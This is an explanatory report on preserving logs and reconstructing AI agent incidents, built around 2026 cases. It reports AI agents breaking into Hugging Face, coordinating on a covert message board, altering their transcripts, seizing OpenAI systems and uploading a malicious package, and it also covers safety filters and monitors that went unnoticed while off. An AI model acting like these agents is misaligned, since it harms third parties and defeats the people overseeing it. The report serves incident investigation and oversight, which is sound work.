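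If one match in a thousand failed for innocent reasons, the comparison would produce 173 false alarms a day. Whoever reviews them would probably spend most of the first weeks finding out why the matches failed. The comparison also has to run before the log with the shorter retention period expires, which for GitHub uploads means at least once a week.

Gaps in sequence numbers are easier to find. Software can look for jumps within each agent's records. It can also compare the last stored number with the last number the harness issued, because records missing from the end of a log leave no jump. Runs with a start record but no end record are also worth checking, though most will have crashed.

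To find traffic that bypasses logging altogether, the operator needs a source that doesn't depend on the harness, such as the model provider's bill. If the provider charges for a billion tokens in a month and the logged calls add up to 970 million, up to 3% of the company's model traffic may have left no record.

Such a gap can last for months, as a disclosure in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows. Anthropic uses automated filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not run from May 2025 until April 2026 on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, where outside contractors test and rate models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the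 blocking and the recording of flagged traffic, so reviewers received none of it.

A later search was possible because the raw transcripts survived. Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent during those months and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the tests. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic said the discovery had raised its estimate of the chance that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

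The 1,197 transcripts average three or four a day over eleven months. The live filters might have flagged a different number, but anyone who knew roughly what to expect should have questioned a review queue that stayed empty for weeks. Sending a marked test through those platforms every day would have exposed the fault much sooner.

A team planning its tests from the risks listed in Anthropic's February risk report would have skipped the platforms, though, because the report did not cover them as a source of risk, according to The Next Web. An operator should therefore build its list of routes from bills and network records, not from what the safety team already monitors.

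### The question about network logs

A network log records each connection from the machines that agents run on, whether or not the harness detects it. In 2026 members of Congress asked Anthropic whether it had such logs.

Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and 21 other signatories sent the first letter on 10 August (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026). They asked Anthropic to release its logs of the break-ins during security tests. They also asked why Irregular, the outside company involved in the tests, hadn't detected the break-ins, what Irregular's logging protocols were, and whether Anthropic had helped design or review them.

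Anthropic replied on 24 August. On 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and asked more directly whether anyone had collected network logs of the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He presented this, not quite accurately, as a repeat of his fourth question from August, which was about whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. He wanted an answer by 15 September, but none seems to have become public.

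OpenAI faced similar questions. The Star's *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) says a letter from 29 members cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected during some earlier tests of OpenAI's models. In his follow-up, Casar (2026) complained that OpenAI hadn't released its logs either.

Such logs can contain victims' passwords and working attack code, which is a decent reason not to publish everything. In September, Anthropic (2026) released the transcript of its most serious incident and gave METR access to other transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. That partly meets the demand for logs, but investigators can't answer the question about network traffic from a transcript.

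The answer matters because Anthropic's first search missed some of the runs that had internet access. A complete log of outgoing connections, kept since January, would have listed them. Such a log needs little space if it leaves out the content of the connections. If each of the company's 200 agents opened one connection a second and each record took 100 bytes, a year of records would take up about 631 GB, or $13 a month at the earlier storage price.

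### What to save first

When investigators learn of a real incident, they should suspend deletion before they open anything. Looking at the evidence can destroy it. For example, one coding agent deletes old transcripts each time it starts, so it is safer to copy the transcript folder with other software first.

A log with a size limit keeps overwriting itself as long as agents write to it, even after someone switches off a 30-day deletion rule, so somebody has to stop the agents, enlarge the log or copy it. Encryption keys also need a hold, because the schedule proposed for the company destroys the key to its sealed transcripts after a year. A hold on the files alone could preserve text that nobody can read.

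Next, the operator should save the data that disappears fastest: the memory of running machines, files in temporary containers and short buffers. The operator can pause a virtual machine and write its memory to disk, which takes about half a minute for 16 GB at 500 MB a second. Doing this for all 200 agents over a shared link of 1 GB a second would take 53 minutes, so the machines involved in the incident should go first. A runaway agent's own 2.5 GB log may last only 3.5 hours, so saving it is more urgent than saving a shared log that lasts for days.

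Requests to model providers and other outside companies should go out at the same time if enough people are available, because investigators can't control how quickly the recipients act. According to OpenAI, the agents in the Hugging Face incident relayed commands and data through services including a screenshot service, public paste sites and short-lived tunnels. Any of these services might have held relevant records. The break-in began on 11 July, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. A service that kept logs for seven days would have deleted the first day's records two days earlier.

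A good preservation request names the accounts, network addresses, hours and time zone involved. Under the Stored Communications Act, US government investigators can require communications and cloud providers to preserve existing records for 90 days, renewable for another 90. A private company can't, and generally has to rely on the provider's goodwill or their contract, so it should negotiate a preservation clause before an incident occurs.

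Finally, every copy needs a short record of who made it, when, from which machine and with what software, along with its hash and the name of everyone who has handled it since. The hash can show that the copy hasn't changed, but if an agent altered the original before it was copied, the hash will match the altered version. So the record should also list every person and agent that could have changed the original by then.

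### Saving evidence while stopping the agents

Preserving evidence often conflicts with containing the incident. Stopping an agent wipes its machine's memory, and cleaning an infected machine destroys whatever is on the disk. But leaving the agent running may let it do more harm. The chronology OpenAI published shows efforts at both preservation and containment.

| Date (2026) | Saved | Stopped, changed or removed |
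|---|---|---|
| 5 July | Storage of the compromised package server | Server taken offline; agents' credentials revoked |
| 20 July | Files that agents had left in an outside storage account | Six groups of containers and 22 administrator accounts that models had created; 311 message-board repositories disabled |
| After the 19 July alert, exact dates not given | | Compromised machines wiped and reinstalled; rebuild of the cluster, database and storage begun |
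| 23–25 July | Model weights locked down | All use and training of the main model involved |

On 5 July, taking the server offline both stopped the agents from using it and preserved the evidence. Doing both was harder two weeks later, when agents controlled a whole cluster. Disabling a repository can leave its contents in place, but ending a container normally destroys its memory and temporary files, and reinstalling a machine removes anything that nobody has copied. OpenAI's description of its initial response doesn't mention copying the cluster's machines first, although the company may well have done so.

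Saving the outside account's files helped within hours. Responders found Hugging Face credentials in them and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in. That contact linked the two investigations. Hugging Face had also found OpenAI's server name in its records, so the companies would probably have made the connection anyway, but perhaps later.

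If investigators copy records late in an incident, agents may already have altered them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) relied mainly on a copy of the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The board's messages run to the end of 13 July, the day agents obtained a key for forging administrator access to what was apparently the board's server. The copy therefore probably dates from after agents could change the original. This belongs in the custody record, even though it doesn't mean the agents changed anything.

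The same investigation is a good reason to save more records than seem necessary. Wijk and colleagues planned two days at OpenAI in late July but made three visits. On the last, in mid-August, OpenAI gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts to fill gaps they had noted. If OpenAI had kept only what looked relevant in July, it might not have had those transcripts.

The model is also evidence. OpenAI moved the checkpoints, or saved versions, of the affected model family to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. This keeps them out of use but available for experiments like those in which Anthropic restarted its models from points in the incident transcripts and changed what they could see. These experiments need both the exact model and the complete input.

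For most agents, a reasonable sequence is to cut the machine's network connection, save its memory, and only then stop it. Without a network, an agent can damage little beyond its own machine. But if it is deleting a customer's database on that machine, responders should stop it at once, even though the memory will be lost.

### Telling the authorities before altering a system

In the EU, the law can also govern the order of these steps. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident, such as a death or serious damage to property, to the national authority. The provider must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, and sooner for deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure. It must then investigate without delay, but it must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in any way that could affect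 a later evaluation of the causes.

Under this rule, the provider must give notice but doesn't have to wait for permission. A short message before anyone retrains a model or reinstalls a machine would probably be enough, and the rule doesn't prevent a provider from switching the system off. The rule refers to altering the system and doesn't mention logs, although erasing logs on an affected machine would seem to go against its purpose. It probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's research agents, for the same reasons that the six-month logging rule wouldn't have.

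### How broad a hold should be

Preserving every log is safest for an investigator, but it also keeps the private data of people unconnected to the investigation. A 2025 order required OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs for The New York Times's copyright case. The order took effect on 13 May, and OpenAI's duty to save new data ended on 26 September, after 136 days. Most of the people affected had nothing to do with the dispute, and some had deleted a conversation because it was private.

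The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI described them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024, so the sample included no conversations from the period when the preservation order was in force. A narrower preservation order might have served the case about as well, though nobody could be sure of that in May 2025.

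If the company with 200 agents suspended all deletion for 136 days, it would end up with an extra 6.6 TB of transcripts, which would cost only about $132 a month to store. Finding and switching off every clean-up rule would probably take more money and effort, and customers who had been promised deletion after 90 days might reasonably object.

When an investigation starts, nobody knows which agents or dates will matter, so the company could suspend all deletion for two weeks. This would add about 680 GB, compared with about 7 GB for a hold on three agents' transcripts from a ten-day period. The company would use the two weeks to trace the accounts, memory files and subagents involved, then narrow the hold to the relevant runs and anything connected to them, and let the rest expire. Somebody has to be responsible for narrowing the hold by a set date, or the temporary hold will become permanent.

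## Reconstructing events from a record with gaps

An operator's records won't cover everything that happened, however quickly it preserves them, so investigators have to estimate how much is missing and decide what they can still conclude. Two inquiries from 2026 are detailed enough to learn from: the outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's search of its own transcripts for similar incidents.

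### The records from OpenAI

Wijk and colleagues, from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked mainly from two sources. The first was a copy of the part of OpenAI's package server that agents had used as a message board, which held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million of these were messages, or pieces of files that agents had cut up to send. The investigators reassembled these into about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. With the help of an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the other 18.8 million entries, which didn't look like deliberate communication.

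The second source was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, which included the agents' full reasoning. Each source filled gaps in the other. The board held messages that were missing from the transcripts of the agents that posted them, and the transcripts recorded attempts to post that never reached the board. When the investigators listed messages from the transcripts alone, they got about 110,000, well above the number on the board. They think most of the excess was messages that agents had tried and failed to post.

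The agents' containers sometimes reverted to an earlier state, which erased an agent's latest steps from both its memory and its transcript. One agent later found messages on the board that it had evidently written but did not remember sending. The investigators calculated that resets had removed 7.5% of what the agents did after finding the board. They considered this too high and settled on 3–4%, but OpenAI redacted their reasons, so readers can't check the correction. Some transcripts also seem to stop before the agent did. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered small parts of the record, although every case the investigators found was an obvious test.

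### Checking coverage with 100 messages

To measure how complete the transcripts were, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had an AI agent look for the action that wrote each one. It found the action for 93 messages. For six more, it could identify only the likely author, usually because the transcript had ended too early or a reset had erased that part. It could not trace the last one. (The report's table lists seven messages with only a likely author, so its rows total 101.) The investigators concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity there.

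With 93 of 100 sampled messages found, the true share could be anywhere from about 86% to 97% at the 95% confidence level. If 3% of all messages were untraceable, a random sample of 100 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.97^100). So even if all 100 were found, up to about 3% of all messages could be missing, and if one was not found, up to about 5% could be. "Well over 95%" is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports. Checking four times as many messages would roughly halve the margin of error.

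On an earlier visit, a similar check had found a much larger gap. OpenAI had supplied about 285 transcripts, which it chose by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web address. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. With so few messages, the true share that could be traced might have been from 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25%, which narrows the range to 20–30%. Its best estimate was roughly 30%, since its search had probably missed a few. It then assembled the larger set with a simpler rule, taking every transcript from the relevant tests and dates that mentioned the board's address.

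These margins account only for random sampling error, not for mistakes in tracing. When OpenAI searched the same 285 transcripts more thoroughly, it found six of the 15 messages instead of three.

The check also does not cover activity away from the board. OpenAI estimated that this board carried at least 95% of the agents' unsanctioned communication through the package server, but agents also exchanged files through outside services. An agent that joined the attack without using the board could easily be missing from both sources.

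An investigator with no complete list of events can compare two partial ones to estimate how many events both missed. Suppose the company with 200 agents finds 900 code uploads in its harness's log for one week and 800 in GitHub's, with 760 in both. The harness recorded 95% of the uploads that GitHub did (760 of 800). If it also recorded 95% of all uploads, there were about 947 in total (900/0.95). The two logs together contain 940, so about seven are probably in neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The method assumes that the logs fail independently, so if a single crash can stop both, the true number missing is probably higher.

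### Putting actions in order

OpenAI's transcripts had approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them with the time and computing power available.

The investigators estimated the times themselves, starting from steps where an agent received the time, for instance by running a command that printed the date or getting a dated reply from a website. They assumed that the steps in between all took equally long. If an agent received the time 14:00 at step 200 and 14:10 at step 240, they would put step 220 at 14:05. That estimate could be wrong by several minutes if one command had taken most of the ten minutes, but step 220 must still fall between 14:00 and 14:10.

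To test the method, they hid one known time, estimated it from its neighbours, and repeated this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered parts of the transcripts where times are easy to estimate. OpenAI also retrieved exact times for 20 actions as a check. The times that agents had seen were accurate to within a few seconds, and the estimates between them to within a few minutes.

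A timestamp error of one minute can reverse the order of two actions that were 30 seconds apart, though it doesn't matter on a chart of activity per hour. The content of the records is often a better guide to their order. An agent can't answer a message before someone has posted it, or use a password it hasn't seen. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose data, a second reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds of others then turned to the attack. Investigators could establish that sequence without timestamps, from what each agent read and wrote. This method can't show which of two agents acted first if they never exchanged anything, directly or through others.

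When two machines log both ends of the same exchange, an investigator can work out how far apart their clocks are. Suppose the harness logs a request leaving at 10:00:00.0 and the answer arriving at 10:00:00.6, while the service logs the request arriving at 10:02:00.3 and the answer leaving at 10:02:00.5. Nothing can arrive before it leaves, so the service's clock must be between 119.9 and 120.3 seconds ahead. The investigator can then subtract two minutes from the service's other records from around that time, which lines up the two logs to within 0.3 seconds.

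### How Anthropic's first search missed an incident

Anthropic started its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. The review covered 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have reached the internet. Staff had identified three incidents by 24 July, and Anthropic announced on 30 July that the earliest dated from April.

That was wrong, because the search had missed the set of runs that contained the January incident. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly.

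The second search, of about 481 million transcripts, also included training runs, subagent logs and tests unrelated to security. A filter first selected the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that contained simple signs such as web addresses and public IP addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. A review on that scale has to be very accurate to be usable. If Claude had wrongly flagged one transcript in 10,000, people would have had 920 false alarms to read.

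This search found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring, but four is a small test. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Earlier searches had also found these four, so they may be easier to find than any that remain.

In the January incident, the search missed evidence that a better search could find. No search of the transcripts can recover the steps lost to OpenAI's container resets, because the record doesn't contain them. Both problems produce the same empty result, so investigators need to determine whether the search missed the evidence or the record lacks it.

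Outside investigators may also lack records that still exist but that someone else holds. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI switched to a fresh package server on 6 July, which erased all the messages on the agents' earlier board. But OpenAI had preserved the old server's storage the day before, so the messages probably survived, at least partly, in a copy that the outside investigators didn't have. The missing action times may be a similar case, since OpenAI retrieved 20 of them.

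Network logs from Anthropic's tests may be another example. In July, Anthropic wrote that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. This suggests some network logs existed, but it doesn't answer Congress's question about who was responsible for reviewing them.

### What an empty search supports

If investigators find no record of an act, the agent may not have done it. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely it is that the software would have recorded the act, that the record would have survived, and that the search would have found it. If those probabilities are 98%, 95% and 97%, investigators would find a record of about 90% of the acts an agent performed.

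Suppose that, before searching, investigators thought there was a 30% chance that an agent had copied a customer's file. The table shows how likely they should think it is after finding no evidence of copying.

| Chance that the act would have left a findable record | Remaining chance that the agent did it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 28% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

The first row could describe a log that keeps one run in ten. Finding nothing in that log barely changes the estimate, however careful the search. The starting figure of 30% is a judgement, but investigators who disagree about it can still agree on how much the search should change their estimates.

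The lack of a record is weakest as evidence that an act didn't happen when the act would have erased that record. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents had managed to cause a container reset deliberately, but they point out that a successful attempt might have erased itself from the transcript. They therefore gave more weight to the message board, where agents had a long history of reporting failures.

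The absence of evidence is a much stronger reason to conclude that something didn't happen when several records should each contain some trace of it. The investigators searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered warning a human about what was going on, and none that tried. A warning would have appeared in the agent's transcript, and the person who received it would probably have mentioned it by now. It therefore seems fairly safe to conclude that no agent in this group warned anyone.

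A lack of reports from victims is weak evidence that no break-in occurred. Anthropic's first review found break-ins at three organisations. When Anthropic published the results, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

Early statements also tend to cover only what a company has checked so far. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but the company was still working out whether the intrusion had affected any customer or partner data. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, a fuller reconstruction later that month included findings about customer content, and further edits corrected the reported length of the attack.

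### Matching records from two companies

For several days, OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same incident without knowing it. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected. The stolen credentials described earlier revealed the connection on 20 July. This was how OpenAI learned that it was responsible, as Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

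Two of the credentials matched. A long random password is very unlikely to appear in two investigations by coincidence, but the agents had started with credentials already exposed on the internet, which two unrelated intruders could in principle both have found. OpenAI's report therefore treats this match as making a shared incident possible. Hugging Face's records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside storage account that the agents had used, and the three matches together are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

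The two companies' records also agree on when the attack ended. Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and agents' transcripts from that day show credentials being rejected. Neither company could have edited the other's logs, so this match is stronger evidence than a match between two logs kept by the same administrator. Agents that had broken into both companies might have been able to edit both sets of logs, but there is no sign that they altered Hugging Face's records to match.

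Published reports are less independent of one another than the records they draw on. Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI and Hugging Face for some technical details of the attack, and OpenAI's report drew partly on their investigation. A figure that appears in two of these reports may therefore come from a single source.

### Grading each finding

Investigators can grade each finding to make clear how strong the evidence is. A finding is *shown* if records from independent parties agree on it, or if a single record would be very hard to explain otherwise. It is *likely* if the evidence favours it but a gap or an error could plausibly change the answer. It is *undeterminable* if the available records fit more than one answer about equally well.

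| Finding | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Shown | Both companies' records contain the same credentials, server name and storage account |
| About 700 agents took part | Likely | An AI model counted them, using transcripts with some gaps |
| Agents had not altered the message board before OpenAI copied it | Likely | Transcripts show only failed attempts, but agents had gained enough access by then |
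| What stopped many agents at once early on 12 July | Undeterminable | The timing suggests an outside cause, but the transcripts don't identify it |
| Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package | Shown | The transcript records the upload, and 15 outside systems ran the package |
| Claude Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation | Undeterminable | Its reasoning says so, but experiments cast doubt on it |

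These grades depend on who is investigating. OpenAI presumably has logs from the software that starts and stops its agents, and these might show what happened on 12 July.

In July, Anthropic wrote that Claude had believed its targets were part of the exercise, because this claim appeared repeatedly in the model's reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on that basis alone. Its researchers had restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and given it clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw one tool result at a time, without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The transcript turned out to support a weaker conclusion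 about the model's beliefs than about its actions.

The same experiments included reruns from points in a transcript where an internal research model had ended its attack after realising that the target was real. The model carried on in most of these reruns, so the original transcript does not establish that it reliably stops.

### Letting AI read the logs

Three people could not have read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so Wijk and colleagues had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. This used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI, or roughly $300 per transcript. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Hugging Face also relied largely on AI to analyse the intrusion on its side.

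The AI readers made errors that took a while to catch. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the altered passages, which the investigators found only through follow-up work. The search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten results, some of which were false alarms.

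The AI readers also often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, a problem that was harder to see. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-sounding description, and the AI reader's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to check the write-up, it replied that the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents had approved the change. A second reader based on the same model may share the first one's bias, so its agreement is weak evidence that the write-up is accurate.

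GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5% of the agents in the incident. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a safer choice for reading at least some of the transcripts, although OpenAI might have objected to sharing them with a competitor's model.

Results also depend on how the investigators word the question. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%. Such figures are hard to interpret without the instructions that the AI reader received.

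The investigators believe that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. Nobody had enough time, so the AI's reliability has to be measured. One way is to mix known examples into the material it reads. If the AI finds all 20 planted cases, it probably catches at least 86% of similar ones. That figure is probably optimistic for real cases, since planted ones are usually easier to spot. People should also read a random sample of what the AI did not flag, because checking only the flagged passages can't reveal what it missed.

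### Limits on outside investigators

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. In their summary, Wijk and colleagues list topics these questions left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI had investigated it properly. They also could not check the claims in OpenAI's own report, which they did not see before publication.

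The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The period excluded the message boards that agents had used since May and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems up to 19 July. OpenAI chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the package server that day, and 13 July because the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place then. These limits are sensible for an account of the attack itself but too narrow to show whether it was part of a wider pattern, a question the agreement also excluded.

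Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out the narrow dates and criticised OpenAI for not publishing the prompt it had given the agents. She also found OpenAI's report less technical than Hugging Face's, which included code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report had no code and left out the examples of agents' messages that its staff had shown at a security conference earlier in August. The criticism about the prompt seems the most serious, because a model's input is often missing but in this case it existed. According to the outside investigators, the instructions limited the agents to one specified vulnerability for each task, and the agents would fail if they used another. Readers can't check this description without the original prompt.

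The investigators had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for each set of data. They also could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down. OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. Their private report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they had to paraphrase others. They say the report notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions.

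The investigators also disclose that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and OpenAI did not pay them for the work. Still, an investigator who depends on the company for access has a reason to soften criticism, and readers should allow for that where the report is vague.

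OpenAI was fairly generous by the standards of other reviews in 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers much more access but redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list what was missing. Neither review was an incident investigation, but in those too, outsiders may be able to check less of the reviewers' evidence when reviewers see more confidential material.

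The terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's four incidents look better than those at OpenAI. METR has eight weeks instead of six days, with an option to extend, and Anthropic has allowed employees to share confidential information. No report from the Anthropic investigation seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

### Whether expired logs have blocked an investigation

Neither inquiry attributes a missing record to a retention period. At OpenAI, container resets and transcripts that ended early caused the known losses. Anthropic still had the January transcript in August. No public account of an agent incident seems to report that expired logs stopped an investigation.

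That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. An investigation that fails for lack of records is unlikely to produce a detailed report, and if the logs expire before anyone looks, there may never be an investigation. Both companies were also searching transcripts of their own training and tests, some of which they had kept for more than six months. A business that relies on 30-day defaults would have had much less to search. The same problem has already occurred in ordinary intrusions, such as the BRICKSTORM spying campaign.
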